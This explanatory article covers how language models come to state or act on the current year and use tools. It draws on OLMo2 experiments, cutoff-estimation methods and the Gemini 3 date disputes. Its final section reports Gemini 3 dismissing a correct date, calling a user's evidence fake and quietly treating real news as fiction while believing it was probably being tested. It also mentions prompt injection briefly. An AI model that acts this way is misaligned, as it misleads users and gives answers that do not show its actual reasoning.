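# Date awareness and tool use in language models that were not trained for them

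## What is being claimed, and what "untrained" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants run on such models, and so do agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. Since the early 2020s, researchers and users have reported models doing things that nobody seems to have taught them, such as behaving as if they know what year it is or notice that time has passed, and operating programs they had never encountered. If these abilities appear without training, a developer's list of what it trained for is a poor guide to what its next model will do. But if the models learned them from the training data, someone who had read that data could have predicted them.

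In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo2-1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for the year in ten different ways. None of the prompts contained a year, and the model answered 2023 every time. An earlier version, not yet trained to be an assistant, gave answers that averaged 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years.

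The case about tools is a few years older. Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models*, renamed 200 of the commands engineers type to set up servers on Google Cloud, and wrote 50 tasks that each needed at least two of them. Given only the task, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo scored 0.13 on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing commands and wrong ones. Given the relevant documentation as well, but no worked examples, it scored 0.45, which is a large improvement but still far from competence.

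### Where a model's abilities can come from

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next token more likely. Repeating this over a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues documents well but answers questions erratically. Some developers then add mid-training, which continues pre-training on a smaller and more carefully chosen mix of text. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or agent. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example prompts paired with the responses they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

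A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. In ordinary use the weights do not change after release, so a model in its second year of service still has the knowledge it was released with. Newer information can reach it only through the text of the conversation. Users usually cannot see all of that text, because the operator of a service can place a system prompt before the conversation, with instructions and often the date.

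A prompt can also contain worked examples of the task. It is called few-shot if it has a few examples and zero-shot if it has none. Learning a task from the prompt, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning. The term "zero-shot" causes a lot of confusion in claims about untrained abilities because it describes only the prompt, not the training. A model may do a task zero-shot after seeing a million examples of it in post-training.

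### One tool call from start to finish

A language model can only produce text, so it operates other software by writing text in a format the software can parse. Much of the work happens outside the model, as in the weather lookup that Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives as an example.

A developer sends Claude, Anthropic's model, a question about the weather in San Francisco and a definition of a tool. The definition includes the tool's name (`get_weather`), a one-line description, and a schema that formally lists the inputs the tool requires (here, a city and state). According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's servers build a special system prompt from such definitions, so the model receives them as text. The model then predicts tokens as usual, producing a structured block with the tool's name and the argument "San Francisco, CA", and generation stops.

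The developer's program then reads the block, looks up the weather, adds the result ("15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy") to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model continues from this longer text, either writing its answer or making another call. This repeats until a reply contains no call.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model receives the tool's schema and result, but never its code. For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic runs the tool-call loop on its own servers and may complete several searches before the developer gets a reply. A correct date in an answer can therefore come from a search rather than from the model's weights.

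Lambert's *Tool Use and Function Calling*, a chapter of a textbook on post-training, treats tool use as a skill that language models need training to have. It explains that developers show the model whole exchanges between model and tool, but usually leave the tool's replies out of the calculation that adjusts the weights, so that the model learns to write calls and not to invent results. Anthropic says it goes further for a few tools, including those for running shell commands and editing files. It has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with those exact schemas, and tells developers that Claude will call these tools more reliably than a custom tool that does the same job.

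### The abilities behind "knows the date" and "can use tools"

"The model knows what day it is" can describe three abilities. The simplest is stating the date when asked. The second is acting on a date given in the prompt, for example by treating last year's election as over or working out that a contract has expired. Google's Gemini 3 had trouble with this in a widely shared episode, when it disputed the date its user gave it. The third is detecting elapsed time. The text of a message doesn't necessarily show whether the user replied after three seconds or three days, so unless the software adds timestamps, the model has to infer the gap from what the user writes or call a clock.

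A model's ability to state the date is poor evidence of other kinds of date awareness. Van Adrichem and colleagues put a false current year in the system prompt of a version of OLMo2-1B that they had trained to expect a year there. When they asked for the year, the model nearly always gave the false one, but its choice between "was" and "will" in sentences about particular years hardly changed.

Tool use divides as well. Qin, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Tool Learning with Foundation Models*, an early survey of the field, distinguish understanding what a tool does from planning a task around it, and treat the creation of new tools as a further problem still open at the time. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MidTool*, break the skill down more finely, into recognising what a tool is good for, extracting its arguments from a messy context, chaining calls together and recovering when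 information is missing. For judging claims about untrained behaviour, a coarser division is enough:

- following a call format, so that the software can execute what the model wrote;
- choosing when to call a tool and when to answer directly;
- finding or building a tool that the operator did not offer, for instance by writing a short program to do a job for which the prompt lists no function.

Format is the easiest of these to train and to check. Choosing when to call a tool involves both date awareness and tool use. Lambert's example is the question of who is president today, which a model cannot safely answer from its weights because of its training cutoff. A model that treats its cutoff as the present has no reason to search, so it will write a fluent answer without calling the tool. A test of format alone would not catch this mistake.

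### Three senses of "not trained for it"

People often switch between three meanings when they say a model was not trained for something, and this causes much of the disagreement about particular cases.

In the weakest sense, "untrained" means that the *item* was new, so this particular tool or date never appeared in training. A stronger claim is that the *skill* was untargeted, meaning that nobody set out to train the model to read tool descriptions or keep track of the date, though it may have learned to do so incidentally. The strongest claim is that the training data contained *nothing related*, neither the task nor any closely related task.

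Developers themselves use "unseen" in the weak sense. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models, describes zero-shot tool use. Meta fine-tuned the models on a large and diverse set of function definitions, each with a user's request and the correct call, and then evaluated them on tools that were not in the set. Although these tools were new, the training explicitly targeted the skill of calling a function from its definition. A reader who sees only the phrase "zero-shot tool use on unseen tools" could easily think the models had not been trained in that skill.

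It is becoming hard to establish even that a particular tool is new to a model. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a small model trained on practice tasks built around thousands of real tools, whose specifications came from public marketplaces. The tasks used live services where possible, and a model imitated the tools that were too awkward to run. If a model has been trained on this many tools, an evaluator who picks a real service for a test has no good reason to assume that the model has not seen it.

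The renamed Google commands show how a claim can be true in the weak sense and false in the strong one. Hsieh and colleagues turned `gcloud compute create NAME`, which makes a virtual machine, into `llmvm compute make NAME`. No model had seen the new command. But they deliberately kept the meaning and logic of every original, and they supplied Google's own documentation, adapted to the new names. Google publishes its manuals and programmers discuss them all over the web, so some of that material almost certainly reached the training data of gpt-3.5-turbo.

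The model's mistakes also suggest that it drew on software it had learned about in training. In one task, it had a few worked examples but no documentation, and it needed to set a port number with an option that the examples did not cover. It wrote `-P`, which sets the port in `scp`, a long-established command for copying files between computers. It is harder to tell whether the skill was untargeted, because OpenAI has not published what it trained gpt-3.5-turbo on. A test of the strong sense of "untrained" would need a tool with invented logic as well as invented vocabulary.

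The strong sense of "untrained" almost never applies to dates, because ordinary text is full of years. Unusually, OLMo2's training data is public, so van Adrichem and colleagues could count the years in its fine-tuning data. The most common was 2023, which was also the year the model gave when the prompt didn't include one.

### Explanations to rule out

When a model does something apparently untrained, at least five explanations are open, and more than one may be true of the same case.

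**Statistics of the training text.** A behaviour that looks like awareness may reproduce simple regularities in the data. Text about 1960 mostly uses the past tense and text about 2060 mostly does not, so a program that only counts such pairings would also appear to have a current year. Where the data is open, researchers can build this program and compare it with the model. Tool use is harder to reduce to counts, but it may also reproduce patterns in the data. Jiang and colleagues argue that much of the knowledge behind tool use is scattered through manuals, code and documentation. Their own experiment supports this only modestly. Mid-training a small model on such documents alone, before a fixed round of fine-tuning, raised its score on a standard test of function calling from 39.7% to 42.3%, but a generic mix of about the same size did slightly better, at 43.1%. Adding synthetic examples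 of tool use raised the score to 50.3%.

Cues in the prompt are the easiest explanation to check when a model knows the date, but people often overlook them. In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison sent GPT-5 only the words "current date" through OpenAI's developer interface and got the right day back. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, concluded that OpenAI was inserting the date in a prompt that developers cannot see. When he added his own system prompt asking for French, the correct date came back in French. Hidden cues can also be wrong. The prompt format that Meta publishes for Llama 3.1 opens with a knowledge cutoff and a line for today's date. In a forum thread, *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, a user complained in November that the software preparing his prompts always filled in 26 July 2024. A model with that prompt could confidently give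 a false date, and the user would not know where it came from.

**Undisclosed post-training.** Anthropic states which tool schemas it trained on, and Meta described its function-calling data. Many developers disclose less, so an outsider who sees a model use a tool well cannot tell whether it was trained to use that tool. One partial check is to give the model the same tool under an unfamiliar schema. If performance drops sharply, training on the original schema probably explains much of the model's earlier success.

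**Chance.** The base version of OLMo2-1B gave answers spread over so many years that a single lucky prompt could have made it look well informed, which is why the ten prompts matter. Selection makes this worse because people share striking transcripts and not dull ones. Small samples can also make published comparisons unreliable. On Hsieh's 50 tasks, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 0.45 with documentation and between 0.42 and 0.44 with documentation plus worked examples, which Hsieh and colleagues read as consistently favouring documentation alone. A difference of 0.01 to 0.03 on 50 tasks could easily be noise, but the jump from 0.13 to 0.45 is much harder to explain by chance.

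The model may show **real generalisation**, meaning that it has learned something general enough to work on cases unlike its training data. Generalisation comes in degrees. On a test built from real online services, the smaller of the two models in the *MidTool* experiments scored 23.8 after tool-use mid-training and full post-training, against 14.5 with the same post-training alone, so some of what it had learned carried over to services outside its training tasks. On the part of the test that required searching the web, it scored zero both times. Researchers also disagree about whether abilities of this kind are new in larger models or were present earlier and only needed the right prompt to appear. Jiang and colleagues had trained the *MidTool* model extensively on tool use, so their result shows generalisation from some tools to others, which is much narrower than generalisation from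 no tool training to tool use.

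## Where a model's sense of the current year comes from

A false year in the system prompt changed the year OLMo2-1B stated, but hardly affected its choice between "was" and "will". Van Adrichem and colleagues argue that the model has two separate current years, which it acquires at different stages of training and computes in different ways. They cite the Gemini 3 dispute as one reason the question matters. Most of their experiments used the OLMo2 family because its training data and intermediate versions are public, so they could compare each version's behaviour with the text it was trained on.

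### Measuring the year by verb tense and by asking

A model that receives the words "In 1960 there" will almost always continue with "was" or "were". After "In 2060 there" it is more likely to continue with "will", "is" or "are". The associative current year is the year at which this preference switches. More exactly, it is the first year *y* in a chosen range for which

*p*(past tense after "In *y* there") < *p*(present or future tense after "In *y* there").

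The left side adds the probabilities of "was" and "were", and the right side adds those of "is", "are" and "will". Present and future verbs are on the same side because English often uses the present tense for future events. For years from 1950 to 2050, these five words together had more than 90% of the probability on average in each of 13 base models.

Suppose a model gives the following probabilities, which are invented for illustration.

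| Year in prompt | was | were | is | are | will | Past total | Present/future total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| 2022 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 2023 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.78 |

The past tense leads by 0.50 to 0.42 in 2022 and first trails in 2023, by 0.34 to 0.58, so this model's associative current year is 2023.

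The switch does not depend on one phrase, since Van Adrichem and colleagues also found it with six other openings, such as "In the magic show in [year], there magically". They also tried twelve sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in [year]", and compared the probability of the whole sentence in the past and present tense. Both versions became more probable as the year approached the training cutoff, then dropped sharply. This shows sensitivity to the cutoff, but not a switch from one tense to the other.

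The effect disappeared when the prompt named an event instead of a year. After "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", which refers to 2028, the OLMo2 models still preferred the past tense. They did the same for nearly all of 29 listed events from 2010 to 2028. So the associative current year describes how a model handles year numbers, and it doesn't seem to apply to events whose dates the model would have to recall.

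The declarative current year is the year a model states. To measure it, van Adrichem and colleagues give the model ten prompts, take its most probable answer to each, average the years and round to a whole number. For assistants, three prompts ask for the year outright, two ask for it together with the weekday of Valentine's Day or New Year's Day, three ask for a story that opens with the current year, and two ask for a summary with the year at the top. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so the researchers give them matching texts to continue, such as "Today, the year is". The researchers searched for ten prompts that the OLMo2 models would answer with a year, so the set probably overstates how likely the models are to name one in ordinary use.

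### Estimating a training cutoff from a model's behaviour

If verb tense depends on the training text, the associative current year should fall near the training cutoff. This would be useful, because the cutoff dates developers publish are not very reliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that developers publish a cutoff to warn users when answers may be out of date, and do not promise that the model contains no later information. The date may cover only pre-training, while post-training data collected afterwards reveals a little about later events. A base model can't resolve this uncertainty by reporting its own cutoff, as *Lüshi-1840* (2026) notes of a vintage model of classical Chinese.

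Van Adrichem and colleagues compared the associative current year with the known cutoff of 13 base models and found an average error of 0.85 years. A method based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was off by 2.71 years on the same models. Adding a month to the tense test's prompt ("In 2023 May there") gave an average error of 0.75 years. More than half of the total error in this monthly test came from OLMo2-7B, a larger version of OLMo2-1B with about 7 billion weights instead of 1 billion. Its cutoff is December 2023, but the monthly test put its current date at January 2029, while the yearly test had given 2024. The other 12 models were off by less than five months on average. The cause of the OLMo2-7B error is unclear, but the monthly test's results need a second check because it missed by five years on one of the 13 models.

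The comparison is also a weaker test than the number of models suggests. Their cutoffs fall in only two calendar years, 2020 and 2023, and several models share the same training data. With hindsight, guessing 2022 for every model would have given an average error of 1.4 years, which is worse than the tense test but much better than perplexity. On the five models with a 2020 cutoff, the two methods had similar average errors of five and six months. The large gap comes from the eight newer models, where perplexity was off by about four years and tense by a little over one.

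Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the perplexity method in *Dated Data* to answer a somewhat different question. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well a model predicted the opening of each version. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia, the month whose version of Wikipedia the model's knowledge most resembles. An effective cutoff for one source can differ from the date the developers stopped collecting data.

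For three models trained on a dataset called the Pile, the method pointed to March 2020, the date of the copy of Wikipedia in that dataset. For RedPajama-7B it pointed to mid-2019, even though the training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched the data and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. Much of this text was in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, because a new crawl collects many pages with old text. Deduplication software had missed many copies, including ten of an article on the actor Adam Sandler. The method had therefore measured something real about RedPajama's knowledge, and the four-year "error" partly reflects the difference between two definitions of a cutoff.

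A third approach is to ask the model about the news. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week, that nobody could have answered reliably before the event. One question is who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024. Another language model grades each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one, and a statistical procedure then searches for dates at which the average score suddenly changes. Unlike the other two methods, this one does not need the model's probabilities, so it works on commercial models that do not reveal them.

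| Model | Developer's cutoff | Cutoff the model stated | Drops in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

The last drop in accuracy often falls close to the developer's stated cutoff. The cutoff a model gives for itself is something it learned to write, and it can be years too early. For example, gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021 as its cutoff, although it answered questions about 2022 and most of 2023 clearly better than questions about later dates. One possible reason is that September 2021 was the published cutoff of OpenAI's earlier gpt-3.5-turbo, whose answers are common on the web.

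Eleven models from nine companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have a drop dated between 19 and 26 February 2023 in the table published by Pęzik and colleagues. They suggest that models with two drops went through separate phases of training with different cutoffs, but nine companies are unlikely to have ended a phase in the same week. This drop more probably comes from the questions, or from how much the web contains about the events in them. Scores may also understate a model's knowledge of recent events if it has learned to decline questions about them. After its last drop, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions.

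The methods share a difficulty. People keep writing about a year long after it ends, so text about the last months before a cutoff is always scarce compared with what will eventually exist. The effect is especially clear in *Lüshi-1840*, where the model's familiarity with history starts to fade before its nominal cutoff of 1840, partly because it was 1856 before court historians compiled the chronicle of the reign that began in the 1820s. A similar delay in modern text may explain why the tense test placed eight of the 13 models one or two years before their true cutoff and only one after it.

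### When each year appears in training

To test whether the tense switch requires anything more than counting, van Adrichem and colleagues built two programs from samples of OLMo2's training text. One counted how often the exact phrase "In [year] there" came before each of the five verbs. The other counted how often "in [year]" appeared anywhere in the same sentence as each verb. Neither program represents meaning, but both can produce an associative current year by the same rule as a language model.

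They did this separately for the main stage of pre-training and for mid-training.

| | Main pre-training | Mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Counts of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Counts within a sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

The jump between the two stages is the most informative part of the table. When the mix of text changed, the counts moved to later years, and so did the associative current years of both models. Within each stage, the associative current year stayed nearly constant from one saved version of OLMo2-1B to the next. The counts do not match the models perfectly, since the looser program gave 2017 for the first stage, four or five years earlier than the models. The researchers also did not retrain a model on text with altered tenses, which would test the cause directly. But a program that counts words gets within a year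 of either model after mid-training, so the tense switch alone is not evidence that a model has worked out what the current year is.

The year that the models state when asked for the current year developed differently during training. OLMo2-1B's average answer was 2015 after the main stage and 2011 after mid-training, when the answers were scattered over many years. These averages don't match the 2023 cutoff or closely follow the most common year in the data, which was 2008 in the main stage and 2010 in mid-training. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), both OLMo2 models answered 2023 on all ten prompts, and the probability that OLMo2-1B assigned to its chosen year rose from about 6% to 60%. Later post-training changed the answer very little.

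SFT could have caused this in two ways. It teaches a model to answer questions, so knowledge already present might come out more consistently. It also exposes the model to new documents in which 2023 is the most common year. Van Adrichem and colleagues separated the two effects by fine-tuning OLMo2-1B again on altered data.

One run left out every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which removed all four-digit years and kept 76% of the data. The resulting model answered 2021 on nine of ten prompts and gave no year on the other. A control model, fine-tuned in the same way on the full data, answered 2023. Fine-tuning on question answering was therefore enough to make the answer consistent, but the years in the data were needed to make it 2023. The model trained without those years gave its answer a probability of 19%, compared with 47.5% for the control. It is not settled whether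 2021 came from pre-training or from clues without a four-digit year, such as the names of products and politicians.

In eight other runs, they kept all the data but shifted the years in it by adding a constant between −35 and +200 to every four-digit number. A model fine-tuned on text shifted by 200 years said that the year was 2223. Seven of the eight models named exactly the shifted year, and the eighth missed by one. This is strong evidence that the years in the fine-tuning data cause the model's answer. A model can therefore state its year correctly even if no developer set out to teach it the date, because ordinary fine-tuning examples written or collected around the time of release are enough. The answer later goes out of date because those examples do not change after release.

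### Swapping and deleting signals inside the model

Similar behaviour can come from different computations, so van Adrichem and colleagues also intervened inside OLMo2-7B while it was running. The model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each of its 32 layers adds its output to these numbers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at a single token.

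The first experiment looked for a place where the model represents whether a year is past or future. It had four steps.

1. Run the model on a prompt with one year, say "In 1960, there", and record the residual stream. Do the same for a prompt with another year, say 2060.
2. Choose one layer and one token, and use a training procedure to find a single direction in the residual stream there. Along that direction each prompt has just one value, so the direction is a one-dimensional subspace.
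3. Run the 1960 prompt again, but replace its value along that direction with the value from the 2060 prompt. Leave everything else as it was.
4. Check whether the model now chooses the tense that fits 2060.

The researchers found the direction using 20,480 pairs of prompts, with years from 1000 to 4000, and tested it on 1,024 other pairs. In 86% of the pairs, the two years called for different tenses. The swap worked at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22. OLMo2 splits a year such as 2002 into the tokens "200" and "2", so the model doesn't receive the whole number until the last token. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) similarly found that language models reassemble the pieces of a split date inside their layers, and that larger models do so at an earlier layer.

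Three controls tested whether the search had found a direction that works only by accident. Swapping along a random direction gave the right tense in 14% of pairs, which is the share of pairs where the tense should have stayed the same. Running the search on an untrained model with random weights gave 0%. The swap mostly failed when the replacement value came from a phrase with no year, such as "In summary there".

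One control used numbers that look like years but are not, such as the 1945 in a line of arithmetic. The swap succeeded more than 90% of the time in several early layers and almost never in the last layers. Van Adrichem and colleagues take this to mean that the early layers treat any four-digit number as a possible year, and that later layers separate real dates from other numbers. If so, the model first does something like looking up the tense for a number, much as it might look up a country's capital.

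A second experiment deleted signals instead of swapping them. The researchers set the attention or MLP output to zero in five consecutive layers at one token and measured how much the preference between tenses changed. They repeated this for every position across 70 prompts. The largest changes came from deleting early layers at the year's tokens and late layers at the final token, where the model predicts the verb. This independently supports the result of the swaps, that the model reads the year, retrieves the matching tense, and passes it to the end of the phrase.

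Prompts for the declarative current year contain no year to swap, so the team could only use deletion. They used four wordings, "What is the date today?", "What is the current year?", "Date today:" and "Current year:", and put examples in front of each to make the model produce a year. They measured the effect on the first part of the answer, such as "202". Deletions often had their largest effect at the first token of the prompt, even when that token had nothing to do with time. Language models are known to direct a lot of attention to the first token, whatever it is. Apart from this, the tokens and layers that mattered differed between wordings.

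Deletion revealed no consistent mechanism for the declarative current year in OLMo2-7B across four wordings. This is weaker than van Adrichem and colleagues' conclusion that no such mechanism exists. The prompts differ in length and form, so the location would probably vary somewhat even if the model retrieved the year from a common source. Deletion did reveal a clear pattern for tense, but that pattern was easier to find because the tense prompts used a fixed phrase with the year always in the same place.

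### Trying to change the year

If the two current years are separate, changing one should not change the other. This matters in practice because operators routinely put the date in the system prompt, hoping to bring a model up to date.

Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OLMo2-1B on examples that all began with a system prompt giving the year as 2023. They then tested it with prompts giving each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the year it was given 94.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a control model without this training. It had evidently learned to use the year in the prompt rather than just repeat 2023.

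The associative current year matched the target in 6 of 351 cases (1.7%). It always fell between 2019 and 2030, so the few matches probably occurred because the target was close to the year the model already associated with the present. The control's match rate was no higher, at 1.4%.

Two other methods change the weights. One is SFT on data with shifted years, as in the runs that produced a stated year of 2223. The other is weight editing, which calculates a small change to a few layers so that certain prompts give a new output. The researchers made one kind of edit to change the answer to "The current year is", and another to change which tense goes with which year. They trained the tense edit on sentences with "he", "she" or "they" after the year and tested it on sentences with "there", so it had to carry over to different wording. Each cell in the table below gives the stated year, then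 the year implied by tense.

| Target | System prompt | SFT on shifted years | Edit to stated year | Edit to tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
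| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Each edit changed the year it targeted and had almost no effect on the other. This is the clearest sign that the two years are separate, because the result holds in both directions. A system prompt that failed to change the model's verb tense might only have been too weak, but the edit to tense shifted the year implied by the tense by two centuries, and the model still said it was 2022. The experiments applied the edits one at a time, so they don't show whether a model with both would behave consistently.

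SFT moved both years to within one year of the target when the target was 2029 or 2041, although the paper's summary states that no method shifted both at once. With a target of 2058, the tense year moved most of the way. Targets in the past had no such effect. This asymmetry makes sense if pre-training gave the model overwhelming evidence that 2005 is over and very little text about 2040.

But a model can switch tenses at the right year and still use the wrong tenses in other years. Van Adrichem and colleagues also scored how closely each model's tenses over the whole range matched a clean switch at the target year, with 0 as a perfect score. The model shifted to 2041 scored 1.24. A model that split its probability evenly between the tenses in every year would score at most 1, so the shifted model must have been confidently wrong about many years. The edits to tense all scored 0.10 or lower.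 These scores support the conclusion that ordinary fine-tuning does not properly move the associative current year.

It is less clear whether the system prompt would work better in a larger model. The researchers repeated the prompting test on Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families without further training.

| Model | Stated year matches target | Tense year matches target |
|---|---|---|
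| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The highest figure for tense, 53.3%, belongs to one of the two largest models, compared with 1.7% for OLMo2-1B. Size clearly isn't the only factor, though, because the 9B model in the same family reached only 1.1%, and the 2B model did much better than that. In two of the small models, the tense year matched the target more often than the stated year did, which is the reverse of the pattern in OLMo2. The scoring is also strict, since a tense year that moved from 2023 to 2099 would count as a failure if the target was 2100. The results show that prompting can sometimes move the associative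 current year, but the effect of scale remains unsettled because no model in the test had more than 27 billion weights.

A model's facts can lag behind both of these years. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, collected about 20,000 questions whose answers had changed repeatedly since 2000. Meta's Llama 2 had a cutoff of September 2022, but its answers fitted 2019 best. The researchers fine-tuned it on the 2022 answers to 5,000 questions that it could already sometimes answer correctly. Its score on new questions for that year rose by up to 62%, with no date in the prompt. Fine-tuning towards 2010 also worked, which suggests that the model held facts from many years at once and had no settled rule for choosing between them. An earlier proposal was to teach models such a rule by training them on text together with its date. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge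 Bases* (2022) reports that models trained this way are easier to update when new text arrives.

Much newer models have the same trouble with facts. Vietnam reduced its provinces from 63 to 34 on 1 July 2025, and *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) found at least 20 models that knew about the change. When a question about an old address contained no date, 14 of them gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. Putting today's date in the system prompt helped little. With step-by-step reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. Putting the date in the question worked better. With reasoning on and "as of" plus the month at the start of the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. Phan and Nguyen ran each comparison once, on 80 questions, and devised them after seeing their main results, so the exact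 percentages deserve some caution. The difference between the two positions is still large enough to matter to anyone who relies on a system prompt to keep a model current.

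## Do models act on the date? The Gemini 3 and December cases

Besides giving outdated facts, a model can disregard a correct date in its prompt more obviously, by treating the date as false or by repeating it correctly and still getting a simple question about next year wrong. Some users have also claimed that a date in the prompt changes things it should not affect, such as how much code a model writes. Most of the evidence is transcripts, screenshots and one much-discussed experiment, so how much it shows depends on what was in each prompt and how often anyone ran the test.

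### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, got access to Gemini 3 one day before Google released it on 18 November 2025. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* (2025), a reprint of a TechCrunch report, says that when Karpathy told the model it was 17 November 2025, it replied that he was trying to trick it. He gave it news articles, images and search results, but it called them AI-generated fakes and listed the details that supposedly gave them away.

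Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to switch on the model's Google Search tool. After he turned it on, the model searched the web, confirmed the headlines he had shown it and apologised, writing, "My internal clock was wrong." Gemini 3 has no such clock. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025, about ten months before the conversation.

Karpathy guesses that he had an earlier version of the model with a "stale system prompt" (his post is quoted in full in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a long review of the model). If that prompt contained an old date, the model received conflicting dates from the operator and the user, and followed the operator's. That would be a much less surprising mistake than letting a learned prior (the model's expectation before it sees any evidence) outweigh the evidence in the prompt, which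 is the usual reading.

Other users saw similar behaviour when the date in the prompt was correct, and their reports are better evidence for the usual reading. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* also quotes Alice Blair, who asked Gemini 3 to edit her newsletter about recent events in AI. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. In the reasoning summary that Google displays, the model called this an "implied future date" and decided to treat the newsletter as fiction. Its reply gave ordinary editing suggestions and no sign that it had doubted the year. Another user reported that in the code editor Cursor, Gemini often doubted the date and sometimes doubted its own web search results.

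The pattern lasted at least until February 2026. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a user asked Gemini 3 Pro who leads the US Department of War. The model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning described the 2026 news stories it had found as possible satire or an "alternate reality". For another question, it took the stated date of 12 February 2026 as a further sign that someone was testing it. The user found that it nearly always reached a reasonable answer after spending a lot of time on the hypothetical. These are a few hand-picked queries, and the displayed summary of the model's reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer. Still, they show that an observer cannot tell from a correct answer whether the model treated the date as real.

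Bayes' rule helps to explain why more articles did not help Karpathy. It states that

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the date is real ÷ probability of the evidence if it is a trick).

Suppose the odds are 100 to 1 against the date being real. A user who is playing a trick can paste in a convincing article about as easily as an honest user, so the ratio in brackets is close to 1, and even fifty articles would leave the odds almost unchanged. Search results are different because the user does not write them, which may be why they convinced Gemini 3 in Karpathy's case. Nobody has shown that Gemini 3 calculates anything like this, but the rule shows that a model could take the articles into account and still reject them if it expected most users who claim to write from the future to be making it up.

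The source of this expectation is less clear. Blair guesses that Google trained the model on so many evaluations that it learned to treat any situation as a probable test. She reports that it often put the chance of being in a simulated environment above 99%. A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* suggests that the expectation is a side effect of training the model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Neither explanation has been tested. A simpler possibility is that when the training data was written, most text mentioning a date after the cutoff was fiction or forecasting.

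Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns of a related weakness, in which the model may fall back on its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts. The guide's example is a prompt that declares crabs to be fictional, where falling back is harmless. The model can do the same when a prompt gives the current date, but in that case the prompt is right and the training data is out of date.

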